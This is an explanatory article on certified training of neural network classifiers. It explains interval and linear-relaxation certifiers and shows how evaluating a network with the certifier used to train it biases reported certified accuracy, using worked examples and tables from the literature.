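# Evaluating a robust training method with the certifier used to train it: bias in reported certified accuracy

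## Certified accuracy, certifiers and certified training

Certified training methods train neural networks, in practice mostly image classifiers, so that a proof can later rule out errors from small changes to the input. A certifier (many papers say "verifier") is a procedure that tries to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the network's correct answer. Researchers report the results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a stated certifier proves robust. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the certifier. Most certified training methods minimise a quantity that some certifier computes, and researchers can then use the same certifier to evaluate the trained network.

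Researchers began to seek proofs of robustness because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) recount in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, that early heuristic defences often proved brittle once attackers adapted to them. Proofs avoid this problem because they also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

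### Perturbations, margins and certificates

A classifier scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. The perturbation set of an input x with correct label y contains every input x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of the 255 steps between zero and full brightness. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, papers use ε up to 0.3 or 0.4. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field, that at ε = 0.5 an adversary could turn any image into uniform grey.

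Write s(x′, i) for the score of class i on the input x′. The worst-case margin is the smallest lead that the correct class keeps over any wrong class, anywhere in the perturbation set:

worst-case margin = min over x′ and over i ≠ y of [ s(x′, y) − s(x′, i) ]

If the worst-case margin is positive, the network is robust at x. A certificate is a proof that the margin is positive, usually in the form of a positive lower bound on it. A certifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. When a sound certifier returns a negative bound, an adversarial example may exist, or the bound may be too loose. An incomplete certifier may not determine which. A complete certifier would settle every input given unlimited time, but in practice it stops at a time limit, and evaluators count the unsettled inputs as not certified.

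An attack instead searches the perturbation set for an error. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the set, computes how the loss changes with each input coordinate, moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the set, and repeats. Failing to find an error does not prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an MNIST "eight" for which PGD found no error in 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, although an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same ε = 0.1 that the network classified as a "two".

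Suppose a sound certifier proves an input robust. Then the input is robust, and so no attack can find an error on it. Counting inputs over a whole test set gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

where true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network really classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and attack accuracy is the share on which a stated attack finds no error. The middle quantity is usually unknown. The certification gap, true robust accuracy minus certified accuracy, is unknown with it, but it can be no larger than the distance between the two outer figures. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an attack accuracy of 67.69% at ε = 2/255, so the gap is at most 3.28 percentage points.

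### Why exact certification is hard

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. The unit is linear as long as z keeps one sign, because it then outputs either z or 0 throughout. An unstable neuron is a ReLU whose z can take either sign within the perturbation set, so an exact method must consider both cases. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. Each is an easy linear problem, but a general-purpose solver may have to check exponentially many, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains.

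Exact certification is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The usual citation for this is *Reluplex* (2017), which also introduced an early exact solver for ReLU networks. That solver could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem remains hard with a single layer and simple specifications, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends this to networks whose only activations are ReLUs. For approximate certification, Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would.

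### The certifiers

Every certifier described here takes in the same things: the network's weights, an input with its label, and ε. The incomplete ones return a lower bound on the margin. A small network shows how the bounds differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each free to move between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The correct class always scores 3.5 and the only wrong class scores h₁ + h₂, so the margin is 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, because it equals 2x₁ when both units are on and is at most 2 when one is on. The worst-case margin is therefore 1.5, and the network is robust.

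Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so after the ReLU, both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2]. IBP subtracts the largest value of each from 3.5 and gets a lower bound of 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, which is negative and so can't certify the prediction. This bound is too loose because IBP treats the two units as independent. In fact, h₁ reaches 2 only at x₂ = 1 and h₂ only at x₂ = −1, so they can't both equal 2 for the same input. Such errors accumulate with depth, but IBP needs only about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, the least of any certifier in the group.

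CROWN keeps track of the shared inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, enclose each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. For an unstable ReLU whose incoming value z lies between l and u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Substituting these lines backwards, from the output to the input, turns the whole network into a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the perturbation set has a closed form. In the example the upper lines are

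h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1

Adding the bounds on h₁ and h₂ cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The bound on the margin is 0.5, so the input is certified.

The lines need limits l and u for every neuron, and most of CROWN's computation goes into finding them because it repeats the backward substitution for each hidden layer. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden limits from IBP instead and runs the backward pass only once, from the output. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this pass takes the computation of an ordinary forward pass multiplied by the number of classes. For full CROWN, the multiplier is the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer. The two methods agree on the example because IBP's limits are exact after a single linear step, but on deeper networks CROWN-IBP's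 hidden limits are looser.

A linear programming (LP) relaxation uses a solver to apply all the linear limits on each neuron at once (output at least 0, at least z, and below the upper line). It is at least as tight as CROWN but far slower. Li and colleagues report that one input on a typical CIFAR-10 network takes several hours to several days. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such relaxations exactly, and found that this did little to close the gap between what could be certified and what PGD could attack. The remaining gap comes from relaxing one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that relaxing the whole network as tightly as possible would be no easier than the original problem. Methods that overcome the barrier use tighter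 limits that account for several values together.

Semidefinite relaxations describe each ReLU with quadratic constraints instead of straight lines. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and these conditions become linear if the products of activations are treated as entries of a matrix. The certifier requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite but drops the requirement that it have rank one, which makes the problem convex. The bounds are usually tighter than those of an LP, but computing them for a network of a thousand neurons can take from several hours to a day. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed their version because earlier relaxations were loose on networks not trained against them. They tested it on three "foreign networks", meaning networks that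 were not trained against the certifier being applied.

Branch and bound is the complete method behind the current tools MN-BaB, OVAL and α,β-CROWN. It first computes a fast bound, and if that fails, it splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases and bounds each separately. If the constant in the example is 2.5 instead of 3.5, the true worst-case margin is 0.5, but the linear relaxation gives −0.5 and so fails to prove robustness. With the first unit off, h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no further splitting. With the first unit on, the relaxation still gives −0.5, so the second unit must be split too. The sum is then 2x₁ if both units are on and x₁ + x₂ if only the first is on, and both are at most 2. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 in every case, and the proof needs three cases instead of all four.

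A branch-and-bound certifier usually runs attacks as well as computing bounds, so it can return a proof, an adversarial example, or no answer before the time limit. Its worst-case running time is exponential, but in practice it is often faster than a semidefinite relaxation. Its speed depends heavily on the network. Li and colleagues estimate that it can handle networks of about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if they were trained to be certifiable, and about 10,000 neurons otherwise. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that hard cases often remain infeasible within reasonable compute budgets.

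### Training on a certifier's bound

Robust training seeks weights that minimise the average worst-case loss over the training data. The worst-case loss for an example is the largest loss that any point in its perturbation set produces. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as exact certification, so every method replaces it with something easier to compute.

At each step, adversarial training runs an attack, PGD, on the current network and updates the weights on the perturbed inputs that PGD finds. The loss at any one point is at most the worst-case loss, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are very hard to certify. In the *CTBENCH* experiments, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an attack accuracy of 72.41% at ε = 2/255, but the certifier certified none of the first ten inputs within 1,000 seconds each.

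Certified training in its original form uses a certifier's bound. With the usual cross-entropy loss and two classes, the loss at a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as m rises. Inserting a lower bound on the margin therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call the verified loss:

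adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

In the example with the constant 3.5, the worst-case loss is about 0.20. CROWN's bound of 0.5 gives a verified loss of 0.47, and IBP's bound of −0.5 gives 0.97. Because the bound depends on the weights, gradient descent can lower the verified loss either by raising the true worst-case margin or by bringing the bound closer to that margin. The network's training certifier is the bounding method used to compute the verified loss during training.

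IBP training is one of five methods that recur in the comparisons. Gowal et al.'s version computes the verified loss from interval bounds, mixes in some ordinary loss on the unperturbed input, and raises ε gradually from zero to keep training stable. The verified loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss.

CROWN-IBP training computes its robust loss from a weighted average of the IBP and CROWN-IBP margin bounds. An average of two lower bounds is still a lower bound, so this loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In most settings, the weight shifts entirely to the IBP bounds by the end of training.

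*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduces SABR, which uses PGD to find a point with high loss, then applies IBP only to a small box around it, inside the full perturbation set. The smaller box greatly reduces the interval errors. But the worst point may lie outside it, so the SABR loss approximates the worst-case loss rather than bounding it.

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which splits the network into two parts. TAPS runs IBP through the first part to get a box of possible intermediate values, then uses PGD to search that box for the values that most increase the loss when passed through the second part. IBP's overestimate of the loss and PGD's underestimate partly cancel, and the result is again not a bound. STAPS is the same procedure started from SABR's small box.

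MTL-IBP is the simplest of the later methods. De Palma and colleagues add (1 − α) times the adversarial loss to α times the IBP loss, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum can fall below the worst-case loss when the attack is weak. In the example, if the attack stopped at the unperturbed input, the adversarial loss would be 0.03. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss would then be 0.12, while the true worst-case loss is 0.20.

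Papers often call SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP "unsound", but the word refers to their training loss. A sound certifier's proof about a network trained with one of these methods is as valid as its proof about any other network. These networks tend to be more accurate but harder to certify, and their developers rely on branch and bound to evaluate them. All four methods still use IBP for part of the loss. Kaulen and colleagues describe IBP-based training as the current state of the art, even though IBP's bounds are loose on ordinary networks.

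An evaluator can use a different certifier from the one used in training. Gowal and colleagues, citing several earlier papers, warned that training on one certifier's loss makes a network amenable to that certifier only, and they evaluated their own networks with an exact solver under a time limit. The effect can be large. For a small MNIST network trained with IBP, Zhang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 89.32% with IBP at ε = 0.3, but only 34.74% with CROWN, which is typically the tighter method. The weights and test images were the same in both cases, so the network's true robust accuracy on those images is at least 89.32%.

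## How training against a bound makes that bound tight

Gradient descent can lower the verified loss by making the network more robust or tightening the bound. Greater robustness helps every certifier, but a tighter bound may help only the certifier that computes it. This is why IBP certified so many more images than CROWN on Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network.

### Two ways to lower the loss

For a single input, write m for the worst-case margin and b for the lower bound that a certifier returns. The certifier's looseness on that input is g = m − b, which is never negative if the certifier is sound. With two classes the verified loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ), and it splits into two parts:

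verified loss = worst-case loss + [ ln(1 + e^(g − m)) − ln(1 + e^(−m)) ]

The bracket is the part of the loss that comes from looseness. It is zero when the bound is exact, and it grows with g. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

gradient of verified loss = − (gradient of m − gradient of g) / (1 + eᵇ)

so a small rise in m and an equal fall in g lower the loss by the same amount. The loss contains no term that favours one over the other. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that raises m − g fastest, and how much of the gain is real robustness depends on how strongly m and g each respond to the weights.

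If an evaluator uses a different certifier, with looseness g′, training may lower g′, raise it or leave it unchanged, because the loss does not depend on g′. An exception is a certifier that is never looser than the training certifier. Its g′ lies between 0 and g, so training that pushes g towards zero also pushes g′ towards zero. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes one such certifier, hBox, which provably certifies every input that IBP certifies. It uses IBP's limits for unstable ReLUs but keeps exact linear expressions for all other neurons. A complete certifier with no time limit would be another exception.

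Measurements during and after training fit this account. Zhang and colleagues observed that IBP bounds start very loose and the difference between the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds shrinks almost to zero during training. Jovanović and colleagues trained MNIST networks with five different relaxations and computed all five bounds on each network. The relaxation used in training typically gave the tightest bound, although they plotted this for only one test image.

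### A less robust network with a better bound

Two very small networks show how the looseness term can reverse a comparison. Each takes one input x in [−1, 1].

Network A has the margin ReLU(x + 2) − 0.6. The value x + 2 lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU is always on. The smallest margin is therefore 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which IBP computes exactly.

Network B has the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Only one of the two units can be on at a time, so their sum is |x|, which is at most 1. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, which makes B slightly more robust than A. IBP bounds each unit separately by [0, 1], so its lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and it fails to certify B even though it certifies A.

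A linear relaxation certifies both. It is exact on A because a ReLU that stays on is already linear. On B, the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ ½(x + 1), ReLU(−x) ≤ ½(1 − x)

and their sum is 1 for every x, so the bound on the margin is 0.5, again exact.

The losses are reversed in the same way. B has the lower worst-case loss (0.47, against 0.51 for A), but A has the lower IBP loss (0.51, against 0.97 for B). Choosing between the two by IBP loss would therefore select A, the less robust network.

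Gradient descent can also change B. Suppose the second unit has weight c, so that the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(−x), and c falls from 1 to 0. The worst case stays at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5 for every c. But the IBP bound is 0.5 − c, which rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the IBP loss falls from 0.97 to 0.47. The loss falls only because the bound becomes less loose, and the network becomes no more robust. The network also stops responding to negative inputs when c reaches 0. The linear relaxation gives 0.5 for every c in this range, so gradient descent on a loss based on it would not change c.

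### When CROWN is looser than IBP

CROWN in its usual form can give a looser bound than IBP, although Network B might suggest that a linear relaxation is always at least as tight. For example, the margin ReLU(x) + 0.5 with x in [−1, 2] has a minimum of 0.5, because a ReLU is never negative, and IBP gives exactly this bound. The ReLU adds to the margin, so CROWN needs a line below it. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would be valid. For an incoming value between l and u, CROWN usually takes slope 0 if −l ≥ u and slope 1 otherwise. Here l = −1 and u = 2, so the slope is 1. The lower line is then x, and CROWN's bound is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

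The rule is a sensible default. It selects the line that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, here 1.5 instead of 3. But a small area does not guarantee a good bound at the input that matters, where the flat line would have given a bound of 0.5.

In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trace CROWN's poor results on IBP-trained networks to this choice of lines. They prove that IBP is a special case of CROWN, and that CROWN with suitably chosen lines is always tighter than IBP. An LP solver avoids the problem because it applies both lower limits at once, which gives 0.5 here. An LP is never looser than IBP if it starts from neuron limits no wider than IBP's.

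Whether IBP or CROWN with its usual rule is tighter depends on the network. Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations on eight networks trained either normally or with PGD. CROWN certified the most overall on all eight, and IBP the least. IBP can be tighter only on networks where something has made its bounds unusually good, as IBP training does.

IBP training does not penalize CROWN's error. In the example, IBP's bound is already tight, and it would stay at 0.5 if the weight on the ReLU were 10 instead of 1, while CROWN's would fall to −9.5. This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues observed when they trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. Under CROWN-IBP training, which ends on IBP's bounds, the weights in the network's second layer kept growing. Under training on a linear relaxation, they did not grow, and they began to shrink at about ε = 0.2. Large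 weights magnify the error of a badly placed line, so training on a loss that uses such lines keeps the weights small. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this restricts the network too much at large ε.

Training on CROWN removes some errors specific to CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues use the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1], to show that CROWN's bound can jump. When the weight w rises past 0, CROWN switches the slope of its lower bound on the ReLU from 0 to 1. Its lower bound on the whole function then drops from 1 to just above 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. Such jumps were much rarer on the networks they had trained with CROWN than on networks trained normally or with most other relaxations.

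### Fewer unstable neurons

A linear relaxation of a ReLU network loses precision only at unstable neurons, so training on the relaxation can tighten it by keeping neurons from switching between active and inactive.

Raghunathan and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, each with a single hidden layer of 500 units. One was trained on an LP-based bound, and the other on a bound on the network's gradient, which limits how fast the scores can change anywhere in the input space. On a typical input, about 20% of the hidden units switched in the LP-trained network, against 75% in the gradient-trained one. The LP certified most test images on the first network and almost none on the second. The gradient bound was loose on the LP-trained network because a network can have small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere, and the bound has to cover both. Each bound is tight only under special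 conditions, and training on that bound can create those conditions. Two networks are a small sample, and they may differ in other respects, but the difference in switching is large and matches the theory.

Modern networks have far fewer unstable neurons. The exact share is too hard to compute, so in *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds for networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. For the lower bound, they drew 50 random perturbations of each input and counted the neurons that switched, which can miss unstable neurons but never counts a stable one. For the upper bound, they used IBP and counted every neuron whose interval contains zero.

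| Training method | Sampled share (%) | IBP share (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 0.53 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 1.45 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 1.89 |

The sampled shares vary little, from 0.97% to 1.53%. The IBP shares vary much more, and on the MTL-IBP network more than twice as many neurons are unstable under IBP's bounds as under sampling. Some of the difference may be real instability that did not appear in the 50 samples, but IBP's bounds also stayed looser when the training loss depended less on those bounds over the full perturbation set. In these experiments, SABR passed only a box of one tenth of the training radius through IBP, and MTL-IBP gave the IBP loss a weight of 0.01.

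Stable neurons also help certifiers other than the one used in training, because having fewer unstable neurons shortens a branch-and-bound search, whatever bound it uses. On MNIST, Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses no certifier, also greatly reduced the share of unstable neurons compared with ordinary training. Certified training reduced it further. At ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a recent adversarial method.

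IBP training also favors neurons that stay off throughout the perturbation set. Such a neuron outputs exactly 0, so its interval has no width, while a neuron that stays on passes its whole interval to the next layer, where the widths add up. A linear relaxation is exact in both cases, but IBP bounds tighten much more when the neuron is off. Lyu and colleagues observed that most neurons in networks trained with IBP and CROWN-IBP became "dead" in this sense. They worried that this limits what the networks can represent, and designed a new activation function to keep the neurons more varied.

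Switching neurons off is less clearly harmful in itself. *CTBENCH* reports the share of neurons that are on for the unperturbed input, which is 42.99% after ordinary training on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP, yet Mao and colleagues obtained better accuracy and certified accuracy with both. At ε = 0.3, the two methods kept more neurons on, while IBP did not adapt in this way.

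### Weights that make intervals exact

IBP can be loose even when every neuron is stable, because it ignores that neurons share inputs. For example, suppose a network with no ReLUs computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and outputs h₁ + h₂. The output equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2]. IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ by [−2, 2] each and adds these bounds to get [−4, 4], which is twice as wide as necessary.

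Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, work out when this error disappears. For a network of two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the half-widths of the output intervals are

exact: |W₂W₁| ε, IBP: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where the bars replace every entry of a matrix by its absolute value. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first, so that positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, so nothing cancels. The two agree only if there was nothing to cancel. For every pair of an input and an output, the products of weights along all the paths between them must have the same sign, or be zero. In the example, x₂ reaches the output by one path with product +1 and another with product −1, and this causes the whole error.

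A network that satisfied this condition exactly could represent far fewer functions than one with free signs. Suppose a network has 10 inputs and 10 outputs, and none of its weights or combined weights is zero. The combined matrix W₂W₁ then has 100 signs, but under the condition, the 19 signs in one row and one column determine the other 81. The condition becomes stricter with more layers.

Since real networks satisfy the condition only in part, Mao and colleagues measure how close they come. Propagation tightness, written τ, is the exact width of an output interval divided by the width that IBP computes:

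τ = exact width / IBP width

A τ of 1 means IBP is exact, and a τ near 0 means its intervals are far too wide. In the small linear example, τ is 0.5. Exact widths are intractable to compute for ReLU networks, so the study uses a local version of τ. It fixes each ReLU in the on or off state it has at the unperturbed input, which makes the network linear, and then compares how fast the exact and IBP widths grow as ε rises from zero. This ignores unstable neurons, but there are so few of them that the approximation is good. On a small MNIST network, its average relative error against an exact solver was at most about 0.5% up to the training value of ε = 0.05, and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

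Propagation tightness measures the tightness of IBP bounds only. For example, IBP is exact on ReLU(x) + 0.5, but CROWN is too loose to certify it.

Networks start training with very low tightness. For a random two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units, the ratio of the expected widths is 0.056. This ratio falls with the square root of the number of hidden units and exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks, that IBP training tends to raise τ. They show that a small gradient step that lowers the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbations (the loss at ε minus the loss at zero) cannot, to first order, lower τ. The theorem needs strong assumptions, including that tightness is the same for every input and output and that a change in the weights affects IBP's widths proportionally more than the exact ones. The measurements on trained ReLU networks are therefore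 stronger evidence than the proof.

For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, the study gives these values of τ and of ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images:

| Training method | τ at 2/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 (%) | τ at 8/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | 0.007 | 69.3 |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 0.057 | 51.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 0.124 | 51.4 |
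| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 0.950 | 48.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 0.977 | 42.2 |

COLT trains on a linear relaxation and uses no IBP bounds. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak IBP term added. Their accuracies come from earlier papers, so small differences in the accuracy columns may reflect other training choices, but the differences in τ are far too large to be explained that way. At 2/255, IBP's intervals on the IBP-trained network are about 1.25 times as wide as they need to be. On the COLT network they are more than 100 times as wide as they need to be, even though COLT is a certified training method. COLT's τ is still roughly ten times that of PGD training, so training against a linear relaxation tightened IBP somewhat, but far less than IBP training did. This is consistent with the loss decomposition, because COLT's loss contains no term for IBP's looseness and any tightening is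 a side effect.

τ depends more on the size of the region that training propagates with IBP than on ε. When Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network with SABR, τ depended mainly on the radius of SABR's small box, regardless of the size of the full perturbation set. With both IBP and SABR, τ rose with ε until it reached 0.98, while PGD training barely changed τ.

### What the tightness costs

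In the table above, accuracy falls as τ rises, at both values of ε. The networks in *CTBENCH* let us roughly separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to tightening the bound. On CIFAR-10, the paper's seven-layer network reaches 91.27% accuracy with ordinary training. PGD training at ε = 2/255 lowers this to 88.67%, and IBP training lowers it to 67.49%. Yet the PGD-trained network has 72.41% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.10% for the IBP-trained one.

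Those two figures are upper bounds, and the true robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network could be much lower than 72.41%. If it is close to the attack accuracy, however, the pair resembles networks A and B. The IBP-trained network is then less accurate and less robust, but a certifier can prove nearly all the robustness it has. IBP training loses little accuracy on easier tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, ordinary training gives 99.50% accuracy and IBP training gives 98.87%.

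Widening a network helps slightly, because a wider network can meet the sign condition with less loss of capacity. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, its certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 55.85% to 56.18%. As they varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers, however, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers.

Whether a tight IBP bound is worth the accuracy lost in tightening it depends on ε and on the certifier used afterwards. *CTBENCH* plots tightness (τ) against certified accuracy for the six certified training methods, using the branch-and-bound certifier MN-BaB for the final evaluation. At the smaller perturbations (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), the relation was perfectly negative, with certified accuracy rising as τ fell, and the best networks had τ close to 0. A strong certifier can make up for loose intervals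 there, so giving up accuracy to tighten them brings no benefit. A separate but related finding is that training on looser bounds can produce better networks.

At the larger perturbations (0.3 and 8/255), this pattern did not hold. All the networks had much higher τ, the one with the lowest τ was not always the best, and networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy. The earlier tightness study found a similar change within a single architecture. With a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, the constraints that come with high tightness lowered certified accuracy for ε up to 0.005 but raised it from 0.01 upwards, where the networks were otherwise too hard to certify. Even at small ε, loosening the constraint helps only up to a point. As Mao and colleagues shrank SABR's box at 2/255, both ordinary and certified accuracy improved until τ had fallen below 0.5, with the box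 at 0.4 times the full radius. Mao and colleagues confirm in *CTBENCH* that, for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, loosening beyond some point still raises ordinary accuracy but makes the networks much harder to certify, even for branch and bound.

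## What the choice of certifier does to a comparison of methods

Papers that propose a certified training method usually support it by showing that its network has a higher certified accuracy than an older method's network. Each certified accuracy is the network's true robust accuracy minus a certification gap, so the difference between the two depends on the gaps as well as on the true robust accuracies.

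### The bias in a difference

Take two networks, A and B, and certify each with some sound certifier. Subtracting one certified accuracy from the other gives

certified(A) − certified(B) = [ true(A) − true(B) ] − [ gap(A) − gap(B) ]

The second bracket is the bias. It is zero when the two gaps are equal, however large they are. When B has the larger gap, the comparison is biased toward A, and if the gaps differ by more than the true accuracies do, it can rank the less robust network first. Suppose A is actually robust on 60% of the test images and B on 62%, with gaps of 1 and 6 points. The certified accuracies are then 59% and 56%, so A appears to be 3 points better although it is 2 points worse.

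In this example, 59% and 56% are both valid lower bounds on their networks' robustness, because a sound certifier never has a negative gap. Anyone who uses network A can therefore rely on the 59%. But the difference between two underestimates can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign.

Because true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy, attacks on both networks put limits on the true difference:

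certified(A) − attack(B) ≤ true(A) − true(B) ≤ attack(A) − certified(B)

If A's certified accuracy exceeds B's attack accuracy, A is more robust than B on those test images. This holds even if different certifiers produced the figures, as long as the certifiers are sound.

### Who gains from which certifier

One way to compare methods is to certify each network with the certifier used to train it. Networks trained on a verified loss have tight bounds "by design" (*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, 2024), so the gap between certified and true robust accuracy tends to be smaller for both methods than it would be under a different certifier. The two gaps are rarely equal, though, and the comparison favors the method whose certified accuracy is closest to the true value on its own networks, which may not be the most robust ones. Adversarial training has no certifier of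 its own, so it can't be included.

Another design evaluates every network with the certifier that one of the methods used in training. This favors that method, often by a lot, because its own networks have a small gap while networks trained with other methods have large ones. A competing method avoids this disadvantage only if its training also tightens the same bound.

The third design uses a stronger certifier for all networks, typically branch and bound. This shrinks every gap, and if no gap exceeds 3 points, the bias can't exceed 3 points. Any remaining bias favors networks that are easy to certify, because a certifier with a time limit leaves more inputs unsettled on harder networks. Some current networks are very hard to certify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of 60 certification problems from six MTL-IBP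 networks, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed because complete certification of such networks had become a computational bottleneck.

Papers often mix these designs. Mao and colleagues point out that authors save computation by quoting published figures for older methods, even when those figures were obtained with a different certifier and time limit. New methods then benefit from better certifiers as well as better training.

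Müller and colleagues measured this effect when comparing their own method, SABR, with CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the published certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP was 54.0%, obtained with IBP bounds, while SABR reached 62.6% with MN-BaB. When they ran MN-BaB on a published CROWN-IBP network, it reached 58.2%, which cut SABR's lead from 8.6 points to 4.4. Part of this change may not be due to the certifier, because the published network's ordinary accuracy did not match the figure in its paper. SABR's lead is still real for these two networks, because the CROWN-IBP network's accuracy under attack was 59.6%, which is below SABR's certified accuracy. In the other cases they tested, the stronger certifier raised the older figures only slightly.

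### Three networks and three certifiers

Raghunathan and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration in 2018, when they applied three certifiers to the same three MNIST networks. Two of the networks were described earlier, Grad-NN, which was trained on the gradient bound, and LP-NN, which was trained on the LP-based bound. The third, PGD-NN, was trained adversarially. The certifiers were the gradient bound, the LP relaxation and the new semidefinite relaxation, which had not been used to train any of the networks. All figures are for the same 1,000 random test images at ε = 0.1. The first three rows give the share of images *not* certified, so lower is better, and the last row gives the share on which a PGD attack caused an error.

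| | Grad-NN (%) | LP-NN (%) | PGD-NN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 35 | 93 | not applicable |
| LP relaxation | 97 | 22 | 100 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| PGD attack | 15 | 18 | 9 |

The table contains all three designs. When each network is evaluated with its own training certifier, 22% of images are uncertified for LP-NN and 35% for Grad-NN, so LP-NN leads by 13 points. Evaluating both networks with the LP relaxation would widen this lead to 75 points, while evaluating both with the gradient bound would put Grad-NN ahead by 58 points. Under the semidefinite relaxation, both networks have the same percentage of uncertified images.

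The attack row limits how much of the 13-point difference can reflect true robustness. Grad-NN's true error lies between 15% and 20%, and LP-NN's between 18% and 20%, so LP-NN is at most 2 points more robust and could be up to 5 points less robust. At least 11 of the 13 points come from the difference in how loose the two bounds are, because the gradient bound overstates Grad-NN's error by at least 15 points, while the LP bound overstates LP-NN's by at most 4.

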